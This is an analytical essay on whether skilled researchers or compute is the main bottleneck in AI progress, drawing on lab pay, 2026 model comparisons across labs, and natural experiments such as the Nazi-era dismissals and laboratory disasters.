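The best confirmed figure for pay is also Anthropic's. Kabir puts the company's average compensation cost at $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year, which implies roughly 5,300 employees. That average includes everyone from researchers to office staff, so very high pay there is not limited to a few famous recruits. The average doesn't show how much more the best-paid researchers earn.

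Figures for individual pay are much less reliable. Besides the disputed $100 million packages at Meta, Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year, in September 2026. Packages this large are usually mostly stock that the employee receives over several years, so someone who leaves early may get only a fraction of the reported total. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

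Companies also use compute to recruit researchers. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the company's new superintelligence group would have by far the most compute per researcher in the industry. He said in an interview that month that recruits were asking for as few subordinates and as many chips as possible. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, had earlier tried to hire a senior Meta researcher, who told him to come back with 10,000 H100 chips.

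These anecdotes come from people with a commercial interest, but they complicate any comparison of the two budgets. If good researchers choose employers partly for their chips, some spending on compute is in effect spending on talent, and labs with more compute will tend to attract better researchers.

### Why a few people might be worth so much

The simplest explanation for high pay is that some researchers achieve several times as much as their colleagues. The eight researchers in Davidson's survey seemed to think so, since they expected large gains from better colleagues. If they are right, high pay is good evidence that skilled people are scarce.

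But small differences in skill can also produce enormous differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for hearing an outstanding one, and a recording lets the best singer reach any number of listeners at little extra cost. A singer who is only slightly better can therefore take most of the market. AI research is similar because one improvement can go into a model that serves hundreds of millions of people.

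Sourbut's version adds a race between companies. A company earns good margins while nobody else can match its model, but prices fall quickly once others catch up, so a small research lead can be worth a lot of money. Suppose two equally good laboratories each expect to finish their next model in 50 weeks, with a standard deviation of 8 weeks, and whoever finishes first will earn $10 billion more than the other. A recruit who saves one laboratory a week makes its research only about 2% faster, but raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 53.5%, which is worth $350 million. If the laboratory hires that recruit from its rival, and the rival loses a week as a result, the chance rises to about 57% and the move is worth $700 million.

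The same example shows why such pay is weak evidence about whether talent or compute is the bottleneck. If the second laboratory responds by hiring someone just as good, both are back at 50%. Each may have paid hundreds of millions of dollars, and the field has gained a week. The prize can also be a higher company valuation rather than current profit. Kabir reports that Anthropic may go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and at that price a recruit who raised the company's value by 0.1% would add $1.5 billion.

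Companies may instead be paying for what researchers learned from a rival's experiments. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute, excluding final training runs. If a new employee remembered which ideas had failed, and this let a rival avoid 2% of that spending, the rival would save $90 million. In that case, researchers' high pay partly reflects how expensive compute is.

The last explanation is that companies can't tell which researchers are good. Leading labs publish little of their best work, so outsiders know only the researchers named on famous papers or models. Many others might be equally skilled, but a company that wants to be reasonably sure of its choice has to bid for the well-known few. If so, letting more newcomers run large experiments would reduce the shortage, because it would both build their skills and show companies who is good.

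| Explanation | What pay should depend on | What should happen after a move |
|---|---|---|
| Large differences in skill | Past results, wherever the person achieved them | The new employer's research improves a lot and stays better |
| Small differences and a large prize | How much more the leader earns than the runner-up | The new employer's research improves a little |
| Lessons from a rival's experiments | How recently the person worked on them | The new employer gains quickly, but the advantage fades as the lessons age |
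| Scarcity of visible skill | Well-known papers and models | Unknown colleagues do as well when they get the same chance |

Nobody has published data that would test these predictions properly. Denain and Wu offer a rough check: if companies can avoid experiments by learning from others, those behind the frontier should devote more of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and both could have learned in ways other than hiring. Hiring a rival's former employee is worth less if the main lesson will become known anyway. Epoch AI points out that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

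An explanation that covers only a few star researchers doesn't easily account for Anthropic's high average pay, although a rise in the value of the company's stock could produce it without any competition for ordinary staff. The race for first place seems enough to explain the largest packages, so a billion-dollar offer is poor evidence that differences in skill are large, though they may still be large.

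### How far skill travels

The fullest evidence on what happens when stars change employers comes from Wall Street. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School, with Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, followed more than 1,000 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. An analyst counted as a star if professional investors ranked them among the best in their field in a yearly magazine poll. Banks competed hard for these analysts and paid them well.

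Star analysts who changed banks did worse immediately, and on average they were still doing worse five years later. Performance fell most among those who moved alone or to a bank with weaker resources. The decline lasted about two years for those who moved between banks of similar strength. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank or brought teammates with them showed no significant decline.

So part of what looked like an analyst's personal skill depended on colleagues and on the bank. Two other effects might explain some of the decline, though both should also have hurt analysts who moved with their teams. Banks tend to poach people after an unusually good year, and the next year is likely to be more ordinary wherever they work. Investors may also have ranked analysts lower merely because they had lost touch with them. A better objection is that nobody assigned the moves at random, and an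 analyst whose whole team will follow may be better to begin with.

AI researchers depend on more of their employer's resources than analysts do, including a laboratory's code, chips and records of past experiments. If Groysberg's findings carry over, a researcher who joins a laboratory with less compute should lose much of their apparent skill, while one who brings a team to a laboratory with plenty should keep most of it. If so, it made sense for Meta to offer both high pay and abundant compute. Meta's results since then are a more direct test, but an imperfect one, because it was buying more chips at the same time. Groysberg's findings don't distinguish aptitude from experience as the source of portable skill, since an analyst can take both to a new job.

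### What researchers and their leaders say

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, every copy as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would increase 900-fold, while compute would keep growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress and how much particular improvements would contribute.

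| Researcher | Overall progress | Better-designed experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 15% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | about 3.3 times | a smaller gain than from removing all bugs | about the same gain as from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | little effect |
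| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10–15% faster | 5% faster |

Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Their estimates are well below the result of Greenblatt's formula, in which 900 times the labour with the same compute would make progress about 42 times as fast. The CES formula with equal weights comes much closer to their answers, with research effort rising about 5-fold at an elasticity of 0.71 and about 10-fold at 0.83. The match is rough because the researchers were estimating progress, not research effort, and some of that progress comes from compute, which arrives no faster in the imagined world.

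They disagreed most about research taste. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, because noise in the results limits how much good judgement can help. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices might help a lot. One also said that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, is limited more by talent than by compute. Different parts of the same lab may therefore have different bottlenecks.

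The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional networks, and Forethought expects this sample to be more representative of researchers who foresee fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents. They mostly concern a world with vastly more labour, in which compute would become scarce even if people are the bottleneck today. Only one researcher commented directly on conditions at the time, saying that compute already limited experiments because there was a backlog waiting to run.

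Lab leaders disagree about what limits research. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that there were more companies than ideas. He accepted that research needs some compute but doubted that it needs the largest amount ever. He pointed out that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Both men ran companies with far less compute than OpenAI, so their disagreement isn't simply between labs with a lot of compute and labs with little.

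Sequoia Capital sided with Sutskever in 2025, calling talent the new bottleneck now that compute was more abundant, but it invests in AI startups and has reason to hope they can compete without the largest clusters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has named a different constraint. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him as expecting progress to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", meaning the ability to check what AI systems are doing. All these leaders know things outsiders don't, but they are also talking to investors, recruits and governments.

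### OpenAI's figures for 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, an agent being an AI system that does tasks such as writing code and running tests. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, much of it from agents working in parallel, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's working time. The ratio measures running time, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output for each human day. Five hours that an agent spends on a wrong approach count as much as five hours spent on a successful one.

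The agents increase the supply of labour, but they run on compute. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days of agent time would cost $1.75 million, more than Anthropic's average employee costs in a year. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but dividing a budget into people and chips no longer separates labour from compute, because a laboratory could run more agents and fewer experiments without changing its compute spending.

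OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. More agents might have caused this by writing code and fixing faults faster. But OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period, and more compute would have allowed more experiments even if researchers had worked as before. A five-minute test also counts the same as a near-frontier experiment. To separate the effects of more agents and more compute for experiments, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who got only more agents with researchers who got neither.

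People still make most of the decisions that depend on research taste. High-level planning remains a minimal share of what the agents write, and people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become an important bottleneck, but it also calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

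A security restriction at OpenAI came closer to a test. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company restricted work on the model to more secure research systems. In the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

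Researchers evidently had other work ready, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chips were sitting unused for lack of experiments. But a company can fill its cluster and still be short of good ideas. Once it has paid for the chips, keeping them busy costs little more, so researchers will run experiments of modest value rather than leave chips idle. The reallocation would show how valuable compute was at the margin only if OpenAI also reported how much less, if anything, it learned from the replacement experiments than from the work on Astra.

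## Labs where researchers and compute came apart

Comparing labs is a rougher test than OpenAI's week of reallocated chips, but the differences between labs are much larger. Some labs have had strong researchers and few chips, and others have had the reverse. The table shows what we would expect of each if talent mattered far more than compute, or compute far more than talent.

| Laboratory | Inputs | If researchers matter most | If compute matters most |
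|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | Strong researchers, perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute | Level with the frontier | Well behind |
| Universities | Strong researchers, very little compute | Still building leading models | Absent from large models |
| Meta before mid-2025 | Abundant compute, a team that rivals had outpaced | Behind | Near the frontier |
| Meta since then | Expensive recruits and even more compute | A quick recovery | Gains only as new chips arrive |
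| xAI | A small team with a huge cluster | Slow to catch up | Near the frontier once the chips are running |
| Thinking Machines | Well-known founders, moderate compute | Near the frontier | Well behind |

### DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on some tests of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Early reports understated R1's cost, though. The widely quoted $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates of the full compute cost closer to half a billion dollars.

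Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at American institutions, usually a single year. Few of them can have learned to do this research at an American frontier lab.

Zegart and Johnston dispute press descriptions of DeepSeek's researchers as young and untested. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for people credited on OpenAI's o1 report, but the median was 501 among the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers. OpenAI's average was much higher, at 4,403 compared with about 1,000 for DeepSeek, because OpenAI had a few very famous researchers. Citations are a poor measure of skill at companies that keep much of their work secret. Some of the career records probably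 belong to other people with the same names, since they place DeepSeek authors at a Boston children's hospital and a drug company.

The Hoover Institution extended the study in June 2026 to 356 authors, including those credited on DeepSeek's V4 model. All 31 members of the core group also worked on both newer papers. This fits the idea that researchers become skilled by running experiments together, but a selection effect would explain it equally well.

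The company's researchers have also invented methods that others use. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory that a model needs while it writes, by storing a compressed version of its notes on the earlier text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The older method trains a second large model to predict how well the first will do on each question, and uses that prediction as a baseline for judging its answers. GRPO needs no second model. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group:

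$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Epoch AI considers both methods evidence of great research taste.

No Chinese laboratory has taken the lead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 until about the start of 2026, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap had looked like about two months. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on problems from a published mathematics contest, but on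 an unpublished programming test V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The gap may have narrowed since. Most of the best open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked third in the world on the firm's Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that China had caught up. But a joint British and American government evaluation found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's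 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

We can roughly estimate how far a laboratory would trail if it lacked only compute. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, and the 700-fold improvement in algorithms between 2019 and 2026 works out at about 2.5-fold a year. Together they multiply a leading laboratory's effective compute by about ten each year, so a laboratory with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should trail by about a year. The Chinese laboratories' lag of seven or eight months would be expected if they had about a quarter of the leaders' compute. They have therefore done two or three times better than would be expected from their chips, which is impressive but far short of what they would need to catch up.

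The leaders of Chinese labs mostly blame a lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng has complained about the embargo, and Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap with the United States may be widening.

### Universities

Universities trained most of the researchers whom companies now compete for, but they have almost stopped building large models. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called the growing inequality between large firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured it using 650 notable models. Of the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The largest academic language-style model, a protein model, used less than 1% of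 the compute of the largest industrial one, even though its team had access to a national supercomputer.

Academics moved to work they could afford. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying Google's BERT language model at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Google had published BERT, so researchers could examine it without paying to train it. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), industry produced 90% of notable models by 2024.

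This is what one would expect if compute were the limit, but while universities were falling behind in chips, companies also hired many of their best researchers, partly by offering compute. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that a large cluster needs dedicated engineers, whom doctoral students working alone or in small groups don't have. A grant of chips would not by itself have provided those engineers.

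Compute matters much less for publishing papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers 34,828 conference papers. Among those about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current systems, 4,851 came from academia and 1,425 from industry. Papers whose authors had more chips tended to have more impact, although richer institutions also have better reputations and networks. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports that more compute did not guarantee more influence for papers on language processing. A paper can attract many citations without improving the best models, so these results are better evidence about academic careers than about the frontier.

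### Meta before and after its hiring

Meta is the clearest case of a company that had chips and still fell behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). Meta recruited many of its new researchers during that summer's hiring contest.

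The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 52 points, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Part of the increase came from Muse Spark's ability to reason at length before answering, which Llama 4 lacked.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new team spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training methods. Using a series of small models, the team estimated that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Compute efficiency across the field improves about 2.5-fold a year on average, so a gain of that size would normally take about two and a half years.

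This compares the compute needed for the same result, so Meta's purchases of extra chips can't directly explain the gain. It is the best evidence among these cases that a change of people can matter a great deal. But Meta chose the comparison and extrapolated it from small models, and some of the gain must have come from correcting mistakes that other laboratories had already avoided.

Meta's later progress is harder to attribute. In August an employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leaders. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that on 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which it had trained at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher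 on the Intelligence Index, by 58 points to 56. That score put Meta ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and every Chinese model.

By then Meta had acquired much more research talent and compute. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $145 billion, about twice the 2025 figure. We would expect Meta's recovery if researchers had been the bottleneck in 2025, but it doesn't show that they still are, or that the same recruits could have achieved it with DeepSeek's chips.

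### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a small team, several of whom had worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In 2024 the company built a 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in about four months, and by early 2025 its Grok 3 model was competitive with the leading models. No other newcomer had caught up so fast, which suggests that a competent team with enough compute can get close to the frontier quickly.

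xAI did not stay there. Epoch AI guesses that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used compute inefficiently, and Axios describes xAI, like Meta, as long stuck in the second tier. Musk then merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and agreed to buy Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, for $60 billion. In July 2026 the company released Grok 4.5, which *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes as the first model it trained with Cursor. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it 16 points above Grok 4.3. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated its successor, Grok 4.6, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models.

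Both companies that had chips but lagged recovered after bringing in outsiders. A shortage of skill would explain this, but Cursor may also have contributed valuable training data, namely records of how programmers use its tools, and xAI's compute was growing too. Musk had predicted that the next Grok would beat every current model, but no Grok ranked above Muse Wonder Full on the October index.

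### Start-ups founded by researchers

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. Its first language model, Inkling, came out on 15 July 2026 and scored 41 points. That made it the best open model from an American lab, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Kimi K3, which Moonshot released the next day, scored 57.

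Moonshot is also a start-up led by a researcher. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, helped invent Transformer-XL, an influential language model design from 2019. Moonshot had been building models for about two years longer than Thinking Machines, and K3 was also very large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Experience and scale could each explain more of K3's lead over Inkling than the founders' fame does.

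Thinking Machines has been better at making models small. Two weeks after Inkling, it released Inkling Small, which scored one point lower with under a third of the parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). In November it released Inkling 2 Mini, a "looped" model that passes information through the same layers several times instead of adding more layers. A small team with good ideas can evidently advance this kind of research. Thinking Machines has not produced a frontier model, but it has not tried to. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the company as focused on letting customers adapt its models rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic.

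### Other explanations

Published methods help every laboratory that is behind. A team that matches last year's frontier may be good at carrying out known ideas but unable to find new ones, and it avoids many failed experiments. A small lag is therefore weak evidence of research taste. Catching up still requires compute, because a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would have to train its own model. Epoch AI assumes that this takes about three months, during which the leaders continue to advance.

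Chinese laboratories do two or three times better than their chips suggest, and training on a rival's outputs could account for most of the difference. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates at perhaps 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Researchers have transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens. If the practice cuts the compute needed several-fold, as Epoch AI tentatively guesses, it would be enough to explain the difference without any advantage in talent. The Decoder suggests that the practice may also explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

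American companies also train models on data from other companies' models. Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of Inkling's training, so some of Inkling's ability came from experiments that Moonshot had paid for. If Anthropic's accusation is correct, some may also have come indirectly from Anthropic's experiments.

The Meta case is complicated in a similar way, because researchers it hired from OpenAI or Google had learned from experiments on those companies' chips. Meta's recovery suggests that skilled people were scarce, but it does not show whether their skill came from experience or aptitude. If they had mainly brought lessons from rivals' experiments, Meta's advantage should have faded. It had not faded by October 2026, more than a year after the main hiring, but Meta had also doubled its capital spending, which could have hidden a decline.

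Meta changed its management at the same time as its staff. The new unit had new leaders, a new structure and Zuckerberg's close attention. Its engineers also adopted what Fortune (2026) describes as a "scaling ladder", in which the company has to confirm its methods on each generation of models before training a larger one. The old team might have done much better under the new management, but nobody can check, because Meta did not try the new staff and the new management separately.

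Google may provide the opposite test, since it has lost researchers but kept its chips. Axios reported in August 2026 that many of its top researchers had left, including its chief scientist, and that its Gemini model had suffered setbacks. A lasting decline would be evidence that those researchers mattered. Google was still releasing improved Gemini 4 models in November, but the improvements may have come from work that began before the departures.

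Engineering skill can also be mistaken for either research taste or compute. Chips rarely run at their full theoretical speed because they wait for data, other chips or repairs. A team that gets 45% of that speed can do as much computation as a team that has one and a half times as many chips but gets only 30%, even if its research ideas are no better. xAI built its cluster quickly through good engineering and logistics, but its apparent inefficiency afterwards suggests that this skill doesn't guarantee good choices of experiment. Labs need both, and a company's ranking isn't enough to tell which one it lacks.

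### Does scarcity make laboratories efficient?

DeepSeek's inventions have encouraged the idea that a shortage of chips is partly an advantage. Epoch AI sets out the argument that a lab with little compute has a strong reason to look for methods that save it, and to gamble on unusual ones. By this argument, a frontier lab may prefer familiar methods because it risks far more money if it builds its largest run around an idea that fails. Both DeepSeek methods described above save memory or computation, as one would expect from a lab short of chips.

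Epoch AI doubts that this gives poorer laboratories an overall advantage. Small tests can mislead, so laboratories need compute to check whether an efficient method keeps its advantage as models grow. Richer laboratories can also copy what poorer ones publish, so DeepSeek's methods did not remain its private advantage.

The record of major inventions supports Epoch AI's side. Google developed the Transformer, and OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that some of these may not have needed much compute to discover. Both companies also employed unusually many good researchers, so this record doesn't separate the effects of talent and compute either.

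Meta's experience suggests a narrower version of the argument. Abundant chips may have let Meta tolerate wasteful methods for a while, but its engineers cut the waste by more than 90% when the company had more chips than ever. A laboratory with plenty of compute can also set aside a tenth of it for a team that works as if compute were scarce. If scarcity helps mainly by changing which experiments people choose, managers can imitate it by limiting a team's compute budget, but a laboratory short of chips has no comparable way to find out what happens at full scale.

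## Natural experiments in the history of science

Comparing famous laboratories can't easily separate the effects of talent and equipment, because the two usually go together. A good reputation attracts able people, who attract money for equipment. A *natural experiment* is an outside event that changes one input much as a random trial would. Suppose a fire destroys one chemist's laboratory but not that of an equally good chemist at another university. Because the fire had nothing to do with either chemist's ability, any gap that opens between them afterwards probably comes from the lost equipment. Economists have found a few events that took people or equipment away from some research groups but not others.

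### Losing scientists and losing buildings

In April 1933, two months after the Nazi party took power, the German government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most university professors. The universities dismissed about 15% of their researchers within two years. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings.

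Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the value of scientists with the value of facilities. The study follows physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria until 1980. Both shocks hit some departments much harder than others, so Waldinger could compare those that suffered most with those that escaped. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians while Munich lost none, and bombs destroyed some science buildings but missed others.

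Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. Only the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run. Losing star scientists did the most harm, because they had attracted other successful scientists to the department.

These results are weaker evidence for talent than they appear, because the long-run effects depend partly on how easily universities could replace each input. The short-run effects show how much each input mattered while it was missing. Germany rebuilt its laboratories after the war but could not replace John von Neumann. The departments' recovery after reconstruction doesn't show that they could have managed without laboratories.

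Even the short-run comparison probably overstates the value of an average scientist. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reports that the universities dismissed 18% of mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, and that those professors had produced 47% of the field's output, weighted by citations. Per head, they had produced four times as much as the colleagues who stayed. At that rate, losing 10% of the professors would mean losing about 26% of the output. If physics and chemistry were similar, losing 10% of a department's research ability would have lowered its output by about 0.08 standard deviations, much closer to the 0.05 for facilities.

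The departments' losses were also not all losses to science, because many of the dismissed mathematicians found posts abroad, most often in the United States, and continued their research. The main weakness for this question is the period, because physics and chemistry departments of the 1930s needed far less expensive equipment than most laboratories do now, and mathematicians needed almost none.

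### Laboratory disasters

In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) tested the value of equipment in more recent science. They searched news archives and official records for fires, floods, storms, break-ins and technical failures at research institutions between 1980 and 2012, mostly in North America and Europe. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists, to separate the loss of equipment from the loss of people. They also excluded events apparently caused by a scientist's own carelessness.

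The remaining 102 events damaged the laboratories of 244 lab heads. Baruffaldi and Gaessler paired each lab head with a scientist at another institution who worked in the same area, was at a similar career stage and had published about as much. They then compared each pair for up to 20 years before and after the event.

The affected lab heads published 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18% fewer when papers are weighted by journal standing. On average, their output had still not recovered after 15 years. The number of papers among the most-cited 5% fell most, by about 28%, compared with about 14% for papers in the bottom half.

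Several checks suggest that the lost equipment caused this decline. Lab heads in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage published as much as before, and so did those who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment. In most sciences, a paper's last author heads the laboratory where the work took place, and its first author did most of the work. The affected scientists published about 18% fewer last-author papers but no fewer first-author papers, whereas shock or low morale should have reduced both.

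These losses lasted, whereas Waldinger's bombed departments recovered. This is partly because a department can hire new people, while an individual scientist can't. The rest of the difference depends on what the scientists lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment generic if a laboratory can buy it, like a freezer. They call it specialised if scientists made it themselves for a particular line of research, like a strain of mice bred over ten years to mimic a disease. After a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did about $4 million of damage in 2002, one scientist said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

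| What the lab head lost | Change in journal-weighted output |
|---|---|
| Generic equipment only | −6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| At least some specialised equipment | −24% |
| Specialised equipment, in a newer laboratory | −33% |
| Specialised equipment, in an older laboratory | −16% |
| Only equipment that many suppliers sell, in the oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

The gain in the last row came from a small group of laboratories, so its size is very uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. Insurers and universities often replaced old machines with new ones. Scientists who lost specialised equipment from older laboratories also moved to new topics more often than their counterparts did, perhaps because the old equipment had kept them on nearly exhausted lines of research.

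Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain these patterns with a simple model. A scientist spends a fraction $i$ of their time building specialised equipment and the rest producing results:

$$\dot{K}_s = i\,K_g \qquad\qquad R = (1-i)\,A\,K_s^{\beta}$$

$K_g$ and $K_s$ are the stocks of generic and specialised equipment, and $\dot{K}_s$ is the speed at which $K_s$ grows. $R$ is research output, $A$ is how promising the topic still is, and $\beta$ sets how much specialised equipment matters. In this version, generic equipment helps only indirectly, by letting the scientist build specialised equipment faster. After a fire, the scientist has to rebuild the specialised equipment using generic equipment that has aged in the meantime, so $K_s$ never catches up with what it would have been without the fire, unless the scientist finds a better topic.

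The overall 16% decline is more trustworthy than the comparisons in the table, because chance determined which laboratories suffered disasters but not which type of equipment each one had. Scientists who build their own instruments may differ in many ways from those who buy them, and the heads of older laboratories may have more money and better contacts.

Specialised equipment also partly reflects what people have learned. A scientist who spends six years building an instrument draws on the results of many failed designs, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler conclude that some knowledge is lost when the instrument is lost. Their finding supports the view that equipment matters, but much of that equipment is the product of skill and experience.

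### Teachers and students

The German dismissals also provide evidence about where skill comes from. Many Nobel laureates trained under earlier laureates, but that could be a selection effect. The dismissals help separate the effect of teaching from selection because the Nazi government removed teachers for reasons unrelated to their students' ability.

Waldinger studied all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often, on average, other mathematicians cited the work its professors had published between 1925 and 1932. He then compared changes in students' careers at departments that lost good professors with changes elsewhere. Some departments lost professors who were below the department's average, which raised the average. This helps to separate the effect of quality from the disruption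 that came with any dismissal.

| Outcome | Average student | Effect of professors one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and they are unusually good evidence about teaching rather than equipment, because a mathematics student in 1935 needed little more than paper and a library. They suggest that people of similar ability can have very different careers depending on who trains them.

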